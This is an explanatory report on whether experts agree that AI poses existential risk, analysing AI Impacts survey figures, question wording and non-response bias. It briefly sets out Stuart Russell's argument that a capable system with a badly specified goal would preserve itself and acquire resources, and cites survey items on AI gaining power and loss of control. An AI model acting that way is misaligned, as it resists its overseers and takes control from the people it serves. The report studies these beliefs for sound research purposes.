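# Expert consensus on the existential risk from AI and how it is measured

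## What it would mean for experts to agree that there is no existential risk

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the chance that AI causes human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss of humanity's power over its own future. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, traces the worry to a 1983 essay by Vernor Vinge, who expected people to build intelligences greater than their own and then be unable to follow what happened next. I. J. Good had already argued in 1965 that the first such machine would be the last invention humans need to make. Few people outside the field paid attention for decades, but governments now do, and they want to know what the experts think.

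The claim that experts agree there is no existential risk from AI needs to be defined before anyone's answers are counted. In one version, leading AI researchers agree that superhuman systems built from existing parts pose no existential risk. Karanam makes a softer claim in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, writing about a University College London survey that approached over 4,000 researchers and answering the title's question with "Our survey suggests not". That survey dealt with what researchers worry about, and a person can worry more about disinformation than about extinction while still giving extinction a one-in-ten chance.

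### What the terms cover

Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, sorts existential catastrophes by outcome into human extinction, a collapse of civilization that can never be reversed, and a working civilization permanently stuck in a terrible form. Disempowerment, the permanent loss of human control over the future without extinction, belongs in the third category. Many surveys count it together with extinction. The best-known wording, from the AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers, covers "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

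The bar for an existential catastrophe is very high. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* criticizes applying the term to events that would leave most of humanity's potential intact, and using it interchangeably with "global catastrophic risk". A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if civilization recovered. The informal term "p(doom)", a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, is used even more loosely. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, take it to typically mean human extinction within this century, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe in general.

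A superhuman system built from existing parts is an AI that outperforms people at most tasks. Engineers make it by combining known components (trained models, search, memory, tools), without a theory of why it works or a proof that it is safe. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes something close to this, called "patchwork AGI". Its example is a financial report that no single AI agent could produce. One agent divides the work, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, a fourth writes and runs code to find the trends, and the first assembles the result. A network with enough agents of different skills might be able to do everything a person can do, even if no single agent could.

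That would be human-level ability. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) offers an intuitive standard for superhuman ability, that of a system more capable than large organizations of humans. It discusses four routes there from human level: making existing systems bigger, finding a new paradigm, joining many agents into collectives, and having AI improve AI. Collectives fit the phrase "existing parts" best, and a new paradigm plainly doesn't fit it. Self-improvement is hard to classify, because a system could start as an assembly of known parts and then replace them.

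Some critics are as concerned about the missing theory as about the parts. *MIRI's Approach* sets out the research programme of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation. It argues that a smarter-than-human system needs extensive testing, but that people must also understand how the system searches for solutions and why it should find only acceptable ones.

### Three propositions that sound alike

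Consensus means that a large majority of a defined group agrees on a stated proposition. In this debate people often run three propositions together.

Experts would agree that AI poses no existential risk if a large majority of them, say nine in ten, put the probability at zero or a small fraction of a per cent. Anyone who claims that the risk is negligible also has to say what probability counts as negligible, because a one-in-fifty chance of human extinction is 200 times as large as a one-in-ten-thousand chance.

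Whether the risk is large enough to deserve work is a separate question, and the answer can be yes even if the probability is low. A 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Growiec and Prettner formalise this argument with a model in which a benevolent planner weighs the growth that transformative AI could bring against the chance of extinction. The planner pays heavily to reduce even a low risk, and may prefer not to develop the technology at all if the risk cannot be eliminated. If the model puts no upper limit on how good life can get, the planner may choose to develop it despite the risk, because the gains from abundance can outweigh the expected loss, but still pays a great deal for safety.

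Consensus here would appear in experts' direct answers about priorities, though the probabilities behind those answers could vary widely. For example, signatories of the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* (2023) agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", but the statement did not say how large the risk is. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports a remark from September 2026 that also gives no figure. In it, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Some readers will take "meaningful" to mean 2 per cent and others 30 per cent.

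The final proposition is that catastrophe is likely, meaning more probable than not. If experts agreed on this, a large majority of them would put the probability above 50 per cent.

The fact that most experts do not think catastrophe is likely does not mean that most think there is no risk, though people often confuse the two claims. A researcher who puts the probability of catastrophe at 5 per cent thinks it is unlikely but does not consider the risk negligible.

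### Ten invented answers

Suppose ten researchers estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, and their answers are 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 per cent. The median is 5 per cent and the mean is 16.3 per cent. Four of the ten researchers give at least 10 per cent.

A newspaper that reported the median as "experts say 5 per cent" would hide wide disagreement. Two of the ten researchers gave that answer, but two others put the risk at zero and one put it at 80 per cent. Reporting the mean of 16 per cent would be no better, since nobody gave that answer and seven of the ten were below it. Without the researcher who answered 80, the mean would drop to 9.2, while the median would stay at 5. But the median doesn't show how much the researchers agree, since it would be the same if all ten had answered 5.

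| Proposition | What consensus would look like | The ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is zero or negligible | Nearly everyone at or very close to 0 | Two at 0; four at 2 per cent or below |
| The risk is large enough to deserve work | Nearly everyone says so, or is above an agreed floor | Eight at 1 per cent or above |
| Catastrophe is likely | Nearly everyone above 50 per cent | One |

If a 1 per cent risk is enough to justify work on it, this group comes close to consensus on the middle row, although the highest of those eight answers is eighty times the lowest.

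The ten invented experts resemble real respondents. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 AI researchers who answered the AI Impacts question in 2023 gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, with the middle 90 per cent of answers running from 0 to 70 per cent. On 6 November 2026 Kauk put the same question to 241 language models. Their median was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of them fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. The models come much closer to agreeing on a number, but this is weak evidence about the risk, because they probably repeat what people have written, including published expert polls. Kauk warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that humans do not have.

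Yes-or-no answers reveal even less than averages do about what experts believe. In *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (2025), Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues answered as a panel of five experts, and three said no. Five people are too few to represent a field, and it's unclear what a bare "no" rules out. Of the ten invented experts, eight would answer yes if they said "no" only when certain that the risk is zero, but nine would answer no if they said it whenever they thought catastrophe less likely than not.

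### Choices behind every figure

Someone first has to decide who counts as an expert. Published machine learning researchers know the techniques, but many have never studied the risk. Safety specialists have studied it, but some chose the field because they were already worried. Laboratory employees see systems that nobody outside has seen, but their money and careers depend on those systems. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 1,171 staff of frontier AI companies, comes from this group. Forecasters with proven records are good at estimating probabilities, but they earned those records on questions that resolved within a few years, and most are not AI specialists. Counting only leading experts makes the choice harder still, because the three scientists who shared a Turing Award for the research behind modern AI disagree. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn of the danger, while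 Yann LeCun dismisses it.

The outcomes that surveys ask about vary just as much. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about "catastrophic" harm, meaning more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A million people is about one in eight thousand of the world's population, so a high probability of such harm is only weak evidence about extinction. Other questions are too narrow. *Existential risk from AI survey results* discusses an older poll that asked only about human extinction by 2100 as a result of "superintelligent AI". That excludes anything after 2100, outcomes short of extinction, and harm from less capable systems.

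A risk estimate can change greatly with the period it covers. If the risk is 10 per cent per decade and stays constant for a century, the chance of surviving all ten decades is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent, so the risk over the century is about 65 per cent. Two researchers who agree about the risk could therefore give figures of 10 and 65 per cent because one is estimating it over a decade and the other over a century.

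Then there are conditions. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another happens. Setting aside catastrophes that weaker AI might cause,

P(catastrophe) = P(superhuman AI is built) × P(catastrophe, given that it is built).

Two researchers could both put the risk of catastrophe from AI this century at 5 per cent and still disagree about how dangerous superhuman AI would be. One is sure that somebody will build it, and so thinks it has a 5 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The other thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that anybody will build it, but a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe if they do. A survey that asks only for the overall risk would record them as agreeing.

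This matters because the claim under test is about what superhuman systems would do if they existed. Klainerman calls fears of extinction widely exaggerated, but much of the essay's argument is that AI has not shown it can sustain its own improvement, which mainly casts doubt on the first factor in the formula. A researcher who answers 0 because they think nobody will ever build such a system may still think it would be dangerous.

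Klainerman also collects three estimates of the probability of extinction, which can't be ranked because they differ in the periods they cover and the conditions they assume. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, gave more than 10 per cent within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50 per cent, with no period stated. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 per cent within three years, provided that there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If Williams thinks a slowdown is 50 per cent likely and would remove most of the danger, his overall estimate is closer to 35 per cent than 70.

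Another problem is that the AI Impacts wording covers "future AI advances" of every kind. A researcher could answer 10 per cent and attribute all of that risk to some future paradigm, while thinking that systems built from existing parts are harmless. A high answer therefore doesn't refute the claim by itself. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey's scenarios left unclear what the AI could do and when. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is still important to know whether most researchers think existential risk is a concern. Both have a point, because the vague question can measure how widespread concern is but is poorly suited to judging one particular design.

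If experts don't agree that AI is dangerous, it doesn't follow that they agree it is safe. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a position paper about one of the main machine-learning conferences, describes "immense disagreement" among experts even about current AI. It adds that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently until years of joint work brought them together. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to a book that argues superintelligence would kill everyone, treats the disagreement as a sign that the field is immature, and describes this as alarming because the field's products keep getting more powerful. The disagreement does seem to be a sign of immaturity, but that is a reason to distrust confident forecasts of doom as well as confident reassurance.

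Some surveys ask published researchers for probabilities, which are the most direct evidence of whether they consider the risk negligible or catastrophe likely. Others ask researchers what worries them and what should be done, or survey safety specialists and laboratory staff. Forecasting panels use people with a record of accurate predictions, and in Delphi studies experts see a summary of the group's answers and may revise their own. Signed statements and joint reports use wording that many people could accept, so they tend to show whether experts think the risk deserves work. Individual researchers also give figures in interviews and posts, often without stating a time period or defining the outcome.

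## Surveys that ask published AI researchers for probabilities

The most direct evidence comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace led it each time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, is the peer-reviewed account of the 2022 and 2023 waves. It appeared in October 2025, but its newest answers are from October 2023. A preprint with the same title (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) has some figures that the journal version leaves out.

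### Who received the survey

Grace's team chose experts by publication record rather than reputation. It wrote to people who had published in the previous year at leading venues, which in machine learning are mostly conferences. Up to 2022 it used two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2022 it invited a random half of the researchers who had published there, because another survey was using the same list of addresses. Between June and August, 738 people answered, 17 per cent of those contacted.

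For 2023 the team added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the Journal of Machine Learning Research. It collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked. That October, 2,778 researchers answered at least one question, a response rate of 15 per cent. It was the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, though the University College London survey has since drawn about 50 per cent more responses.

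AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) tested the effect of payment by offering $50 to 1,003 randomly chosen researchers and nothing to another 1,003. More of the paid group answered, so the team decided to pay everybody. The invitation gave the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. Of those who answered any questions, 95 per cent reached the end. Critics still object to the response rate and some of the wording.

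The change from two venues to six seems to have had little effect on comparisons between years. About 58 per cent of the 2023 participants had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and their opinions were very close to those of the whole sample.

An "expert" here is anyone with a recent paper at one of these venues, whether or not the paper was about risk. Only 10.3 per cent of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Most of the answers are therefore quick judgements, which limits how much readers can learn from them about the risk itself. This matters less for finding out whether researchers agree that there is no risk, because that question is about their beliefs.

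### Random assignment

The full list of questions was too long for one sitting, so the survey software gave each researcher a random selection. Most questions went to between 5 and 50 per cent of respondents. Only 655 of the 2,778 respondents answered the question about extinction within 100 years, mostly because about three quarters of all respondents never saw it. On average, 96 per cent of those who saw an ordinary question answered it.

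Each respondent saw one of three versions of the extinction question, chosen at random. About half saw one version, and about a quarter saw each of the other two. Random assignment should give the three groups nearly the same range of opinions, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the wording is the likely cause.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that random assignment also allows an inference from one group to the whole sample. The researchers asked about the risk over the next 100 years gave a median of 5 per cent. The risk over all time cannot be smaller, so the median researcher in the whole sample, if consistent, should put that risk at 5 per cent or more.

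### The four questions

Every respondent received a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, then divide 100 per cent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction).

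Each respondent then received one of the three extinction questions. The first covered extinction, or equally lasting and severe disempowerment, from any future progress in AI. The second covered only such outcomes caused by human inability to control advanced AI systems. The third was the same as the first, but with a 100-year limit.

| Question, October 2023 | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave 10 per cent or more |
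|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, through loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same from any AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

On each of the four questions, a majority of respondents gave a probability of at least 5 per cent. The share was 57.8 per cent on the HLMI question.

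Respondents gave higher probabilities when asked the narrower question about loss of control, which is odd because losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could destroy or disempower humanity. Deliberate misuse is another. The means differ by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times the standard error calculated from the spreads that Grace and colleagues give in the preprint, which is hard to attribute to chance. Perhaps naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. Whatever the reason, these numbers aren't precise enough to rely on the difference between 5 and 10 per cent.

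By contrast, the mean was only 1.8 percentage points lower with the 100-year limit than without it, a gap that chance could explain. Either the respondents placed most of the danger in the next century or they paid little attention to the limit.

The HLMI question comes closest to testing the claim that superhuman systems would be safe, because it assumes that HLMI exists. If most of the danger comes from HLMI, that assumption should raise the estimates, yet this question has the lowest mean of the four. Some respondents may have counted disempowerment under "on balance bad", which received 18 per cent on average. Respondents also had to divide 100 points among five outcomes, and may have given the last one less than they would have if asked only about extinction. A person could fairly quote either the 9 per cent or the 19.4 per cent, depending on whether they wanted the risk to look small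 or large.

"The median researcher" is imprecise here too, because the five medians for the HLMI question cannot be one person's answers. From best outcome to worst, they were 10, 25, 20, 15 and 5 per cent, which add up to only 75. The means were 23, 29, 21, 18 and 9 per cent, which add up to 100.

### How many said zero

A researcher who is sure that AI poses no existential risk should answer zero. The paper does not report how many did. On the HLMI question, at most 36 per cent can have given zero to the extremely bad outcome, because 64 per cent of respondents gave a non-zero probability to both that outcome and the extremely good one. The true share is smaller if anybody ruled out only the extremely good outcome.

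For the extinction questions, the preprint gives the interquartile range, which is the distance between the answers a quarter and three quarters of the way up a ranked list. For the broad question, the range is 19 points and the median is 5 per cent. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the quartiles were probably 1 and 20 per cent, which would mean that fewer than a quarter of respondents gave zero. Kauk reports that the middle 90 per cent of answers start at 0, so at least about one in twenty respondents must have given zero or a number that rounds to it.

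The 100-year question has a range of 19.9 points, which points to quartiles of 0.1 and 20 per cent. If that is right, about a quarter of the researchers put the risk this century at one in a thousand or lower. They are a real group of sceptics, though about as many of their colleagues gave 20 per cent or more. (These quartiles are guesses from rounded figures, but AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers, so anyone can count them.)

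### Optimists who still see a danger

Sixty-eight per cent of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48 per cent, or about a third of the whole sample, still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Of the pessimists, 59 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely good outcomes.

A journalist could therefore use answers to the same question to report accurately either that two thirds of AI researchers are optimistic or that most of them see at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe.

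Few respondents were certain of disaster. One in ten gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of 25 per cent or more. Grace and colleagues conclude from the wide spread of answers that there is no strong evidence, understood by all experts, that such an outcome is either certain or implausible. This limited conclusion seems right. If the field knew of a decisive argument for safety, more than half of its published researchers would be unlikely to give such outcomes a probability of 5 per cent or more.

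### Leading researchers and everyone else

The claim that researchers see no risk is often about *leading* researchers, whose views might be outweighed by those of junior colleagues in a sample of all recent authors. AI Impacts checked this by counting the researchers who gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5 per cent. The share was very similar among highly cited researchers and in the whole sample. It was 59.0 per cent among those whose papers had at least 1,000 citations, 56.3 per cent among those with at least 10,000, and 57.8 per cent overall.

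Long experience had a slightly larger effect. The share giving 5 per cent or more was 54.4 per cent among people who had spent at least five years in their current field, 51.4 per cent after ten years and 48.0 per cent after twenty. The paper does not report the sizes of these groups, and the most senior ones must be fairly small. Still, about half of the most experienced researchers gave 5 per cent or more, so there is no sign that eminent researchers have reached a consensus that the rest of the field does not share.

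On the extinction questions, researchers in universities and in industry both gave a median of 5 per cent. Those who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for both Europe and North America. People who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9 per cent, and those who had thought little about it gave 5 per cent. Thinking about the risk may make people take it more seriously, or people who are already worried may spend more time thinking about it. The survey can't separate these two explanations.

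### What they expected the systems to be like

Most respondents did not expect HLMI within the next few years when they gave these answers. Their combined forecast gave it a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047, assuming science continued without major disruption. Another group forecast the full automation of labour, defined as when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Although this is nearly the same milestone, their combined forecast did not reach 50 per cent until 2116. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap.

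AI Impacts also asked about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. It presented the argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. Of 299 respondents, 29 per cent thought the argument likely to be broadly correct, 24 per cent gave it about an even chance and 47 per cent thought it unlikely. A different group, asked to assume that HLMI exists, gave a median probability of 10 per cent that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of that point, and 60 per cent within thirty years.

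The team asked respondents how likely it was that users in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for a typical leading AI system's choices. Of the 912 people who answered, 61 per cent put the chance below 40 per cent, and one in five thought it better than even. Of those asked about the leading systems of 2043, 82 per cent thought it likely that at least some would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals, and 69 per cent thought it likely that some would often behave in ways that surprise people. Of the eleven traits in the question, the median respondent gave less than an even chance only to taking actions to gain power.

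Most of these experts did not expect experts to understand systems made from familiar parts. This undercuts the argument that such systems must be safe because experts will understand them. It does not show that the systems would be catastrophic, because a system can be surprising and harmless.

### What they wanted done

Of 1,329 respondents, 70 per cent thought society should give safety research more priority than it had, 22 per cent were content with the current level and 8 per cent wanted less. According to AI Impacts, a third wanted "much more", over twice the share in 2016. The survey defined safety research broadly, including work to make AI systems easier to interpret and to formally check their behaviour, and half of the respondents also saw bias listed as an example. A researcher could support all of that without considering extinction, so the 70 per cent is evidence of concern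 about AI's risks in general.

Another set of questions dealt more directly with existential risk. It began with an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly capable system pursuing a badly specified goal gives people what they ask for, which may not be what they want. Russell also argued that such a system would try to preserve itself and acquire resources, because both help it succeed at its task. Of 1,322 respondents, 5 per cent said that this was not a real problem and 9 per cent said that it was not an important one. The other 86 per cent called it at least moderately important, including 54 per cent who called it very important or among the most important in the field.

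But respondents disagreed about how valuable it was to work on Russell's problem today compared with other problems in AI, with 31 per cent considering it more valuable, 30 per cent less valuable and 39 per cent about as valuable. A majority, 57 per cent, considered it harder. Many researchers evidently accepted that the danger was real in principle but saw no hurry, which fits with forecasts that placed HLMI decades away.

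Some of this survey's results also support sceptics. Of the 671 respondents who answered the question, 55 per cent said that people's concerns about future AI risks were "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" due to misunderstandings of AI research. When asked about eleven worrying scenarios for the next thirty years, 86 per cent of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 79 per cent thought the same of manipulation of public opinion. These were the two highest shares. Neither result conflicts with a median estimate of 5 per cent for extinction.

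Respondents were split on how fast AI should progress. Asked which rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35 per cent chose slower than the current speed, 38 per cent chose faster and 27 per cent chose no change. Opinion may have shifted since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

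### From 2016 to 2023

AI Impacts kept the questions almost identical from wave to wave. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, reports a separate survey that used answers from 2019, between the first two waves. The survey went to 2,652 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018, and 524 took part, about 20 per cent. Grace and colleagues report its main results. The sample was separate, but the team was not wholly independent, because Zhang and a co-author, Allan Dafoe, had also worked on the 2016 survey with Grace.

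| | 2016 | 2019 (Zhang) | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median for extremely good outcomes | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median for extremely bad outcomes | 5% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean for extremely bad outcomes | – | – | 14% | 9% |
| Gave 10 per cent or more to extremely bad outcomes | – | – | 48% | 38% |
| Want more priority for safety research | 49% | – | 68% | 70% |
| Year by which HLMI has a 50 per cent chance | 2061 | – | 2060 | 2047 |

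The median was 5 per cent in 2023, the same as in 2016, when few people outside the field were talking about AI risk. The 2023 survey followed the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and two widely publicised open letters about AI risk, one of which was the Center for AI Safety's statement. The unchanged median is hard to explain if researchers simply picked up their worry from the news.

When many people give the same round number, the median can stay the same even if other answers shift considerably. This seems to have happened between 2022 and 2023, when the share of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 10 per cent fell from 48 to 38 per cent. With 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, that drop is too large to be sampling noise. Over the same period, researchers came to expect HLMI thirteen years sooner but, by this measure, became somewhat less afraid of it.

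The answers to the extinction questions don't confirm the fall. The mean for the broad version rose from 15.7 to 16.2 per cent and the mean for loss of control fell from 20.5 to 19.4, with both medians unchanged. But only about 150 people answered each version in 2022, so the surveys could easily have missed a real change of two or three points. The safest reading is that opinion about the danger changed much less that year than opinion about the timing.

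Zhang's median of 2 per cent is the lowest in the table, and it's unclear why. The respondents came from the same two conferences as in 2016 and 2022, and they were also more hopeful than the later samples about extremely good outcomes. A sceptic could reasonably cite this survey as evidence that the usual 5 per cent is too high. Even so, half of its respondents put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 2 per cent or more, a level of risk that would be unacceptable for a bridge or an aeroplane.

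The 2024 wave collected newer answers, but its results do not appear to have been published. AI Impacts described them as "coming soon" in an FAQ written after the journal paper appeared in October 2025. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), a prediction market on the next median, was still unresolved in March 2026, pending those results.

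### The claim of no risk in October 2023

The claim that nine in ten researchers consider the risk negligible is false by a wide margin for those who answered in 2023. On the HLMI question, 58 per cent of respondents gave 5 per cent or more, so at most 42 per cent could have considered the risk negligible. On the broad extinction question, 47 per cent gave at least 10 per cent. The claim was also false in 2022, when 48 per cent gave at least 10 per cent on the HLMI question.

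The opposite claim, that experts expected catastrophe, is just as clearly wrong. Only one in ten respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of 25 per cent or more, so at most one in ten thought them more likely than not. The loss-of-control question drew the highest answers, but its upper quartile was probably about 30 per cent, which would mean that fewer than a quarter of respondents answered above 50 per cent.

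Respondents came closest to agreeing that the problem deserves attention. Eighty-six per cent called Russell's problem at least moderately important, and 70 per cent wanted more safety research. They could answer both questions without committing to a probability, which may partly explain why the figures are so high.

The survey refutes the general claim that AI researchers saw no existential risk. But no question mentioned how engineers would build the dangerous system, so the survey does not show what researchers thought about superhuman systems made from parts that already existed. In 2023 most of them expected HLMI of any kind to be decades away.

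## How wording and non-response change the answers

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of the roughly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited to take its 2023 survey, but he declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them were asked from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some also required respondents to assume that somebody will build high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which not every researcher accepts, and he thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

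### Questions that suggest a danger

Dietterich is right that asking respondents to assume HLMI will exist matters, because a researcher who doubts it ever will may still think it would be dangerous. But only one of the four risk questions included this assumption, and its answers had the lowest mean, so the assumption can't explain the survey's headline figures.

His broader complaint is that asking researchers about extinction promotes the idea that AI might cause it. AI Impacts replies that four differently worded questions gave similar medians. Half of the respondents also rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction. And the team tested the questions on volunteers who thought aloud as they answered, to learn how people understood them.

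This reply shows that small changes in wording make little difference. It doesn't show what researchers would have said unprompted, because all four questions named extinction and asked for a percentage. The four results also aren't independent, because respondents answered the HLMI question first and one of the extinction questions at the end, and someone who has already answered 5% will tend to repeat it.

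Asking about extinction may itself change people's estimates. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris 2023), written with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a long-known pattern in which people treat very unlikely events as impossible in ordinary life but overestimate their probability when asked about them. If extinction from AI is very unlikely, the survey probably pushed the answers up. If it isn't, the mistake is people's everyday neglect of the risk. Researchers could check for this effect by asking a random half of respondents for the probability that humanity survives and keeps control of its future, then seeing whether the two halves' answers add up to 100%. None of the four questions was tested this way.

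The extinction questions also covered disempowerment, and some respondents' comments discussed outcomes other than extinction. AI Impacts concedes that it isn't clear what respondents had in mind. Headlines in January 2024 nonetheless reported a 5 per cent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The survey supports that figure for existential catastrophe, but the figure for literal extinction could be much lower.

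Critics also pointed out that some of AI Impacts' funders belong to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity's survival. AI Impacts answers that it has little reason to please anyone because such work is easy to fund, and that it spent much of the money on paying respondents to make the sample less biased. This is a fair defence of how the team collected the answers, but a weaker one of its choice of questions, which was Dietterich's original complaint.

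### The 85 per cent who did not answer

Only 15 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part in its survey. If worried researchers were more willing to answer than unworried ones, the survey overstates the share of researchers who are worried. This non-response bias was the main topic in the comments on Grace's post presenting the results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024). A commenter called "lilly" argued that unconcerned researchers may never have opened the survey, and pointed out that leading medical journals ask for response rates above 60 per cent.

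AI Impacts defends the survey's 15 per cent response rate as normal. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26 per cent, and its results imply a rate of about 10 per cent for an invitation list of over 20,000 people. Even if the rate is normal, the sample could still be biased. We can calculate how much more likely worried researchers would have to be to respond than others before the conclusion changed.

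Let p be the true share of researchers who are worried, and suppose that they are r times as likely to answer as everyone else. The worried share among respondents, s, is then

s = rp / (rp + 1 − p).

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = s / (r − s(r − 1)).

In 2023 about 40 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome. If these respondents were three times as likely to answer the survey as everyone else, the true share would be about 18 per cent (0.4 / (3 − 0.8)). For the true share to be 5 per cent, they would have to be nearly 13 times as likely to answer. The table also shows this calculation for the 58 per cent who gave at least a 5 per cent chance.

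| How many times as likely the worried were to answer (r) | True share, if 40% of respondents are worried | True share, if 58% of respondents are worried |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 (less likely than others) | 50% | 67% |
| 1 (no bias) | 40% | 58% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 48% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 18% | 32% |
| 5 | 12% | 22% |
| 13 | 5% | 10% |

The formula leaves out the response rate, which also limits how low the true share can be. If 15 per cent of the researchers contacted answered and 40 per cent of those were worried, the worried respondents make up 6 per cent of everyone contacted. The true share can't be lower than that even if none of the non-respondents were worried, so the bottom row's 5 per cent is impossible.

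The 58 per cent figure bears more directly on whether experts agree that the risk is negligible. If nine in ten researchers really put the chance below 5 per cent, the survey could have produced this figure only if 87 per cent of the other tenth had answered, compared with 7 per cent of the majority. Such a gap is possible, but it is very hard to believe that an email about "the future of AI progress" would produce it.

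Paul Christiano made a version of this argument in the comments on Grace's post. If concerned researchers were three times as likely to answer, Christiano calculated, the true figure would fall from 40 per cent to roughly 20 per cent. That would be a significant revision, though in Christiano's view no larger than other sources of error in the survey. But Christiano thought a factor of three, or even two, implausibly large, because the invitation gave worried people no obvious reason to respond. The biggest measured differences between groups, such as junior and senior authors, were around 1.5. On that basis, the true figure might be 30 or 50 per cent, which the formula gives for r = 1.5 and r = 2/3.

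Lilly replied that a large bias was still possible with 85 per cent of the sample missing. Two computer science professors had told Lilly that their colleagues seemed less concerned than the survey suggested, but Christiano's impression of academics matched the survey. Grace asked why anyone should trust such impressions more than 2,778 answers. This is a good question, because people's friends are a far more selective sample than the survey's respondents.

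The measured differences between groups are mostly reassuring about non-response bias. AI Impacts looked up demographic details for many of the non-respondents. Women answered at about 66 per cent of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. But only about one in ten of the researchers were women, so weighting them correctly would change any percentage in the survey by less than four points. People who took their first degree in Asia answered at 84 per cent of the average rate and gave higher risk estimates, so correcting for their lower response rate would raise the overall risk estimates.

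Still, r is about opinions, and nobody can look up the opinions of people who didn't answer. Here the evidence is indirect:

- About 15 per cent of those who opened the survey left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages of questions, and only the third mentioned extinction.
- Hardly anyone who started dropped out. Even if the least concerned 5 per cent had left early, and another 5 per cent had skipped the extinction question, the median would still be 5 per cent.
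- The median was the same among respondents who had thought little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. People that uninterested are unlikely to have taken part in order to raise an alarm.
- In 2022 Grace sent invitations under various logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is well known for its pessimism. Response rates were 8 to 9 per cent with every combination, though Grace says this was not a careful experiment.

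The third item seems the most persuasive, because the figure stays the same when the people whom critics suspect of inflating it are removed. It doesn't account for unworried people who decline on purpose, and Dietterich shows that they exist. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link for explaining their refusal. Only twelve people out of tens of thousands used it, which is too few to establish a rate. Two of them said they wanted to avoid the effects they expected from such research, for example drawing attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems".

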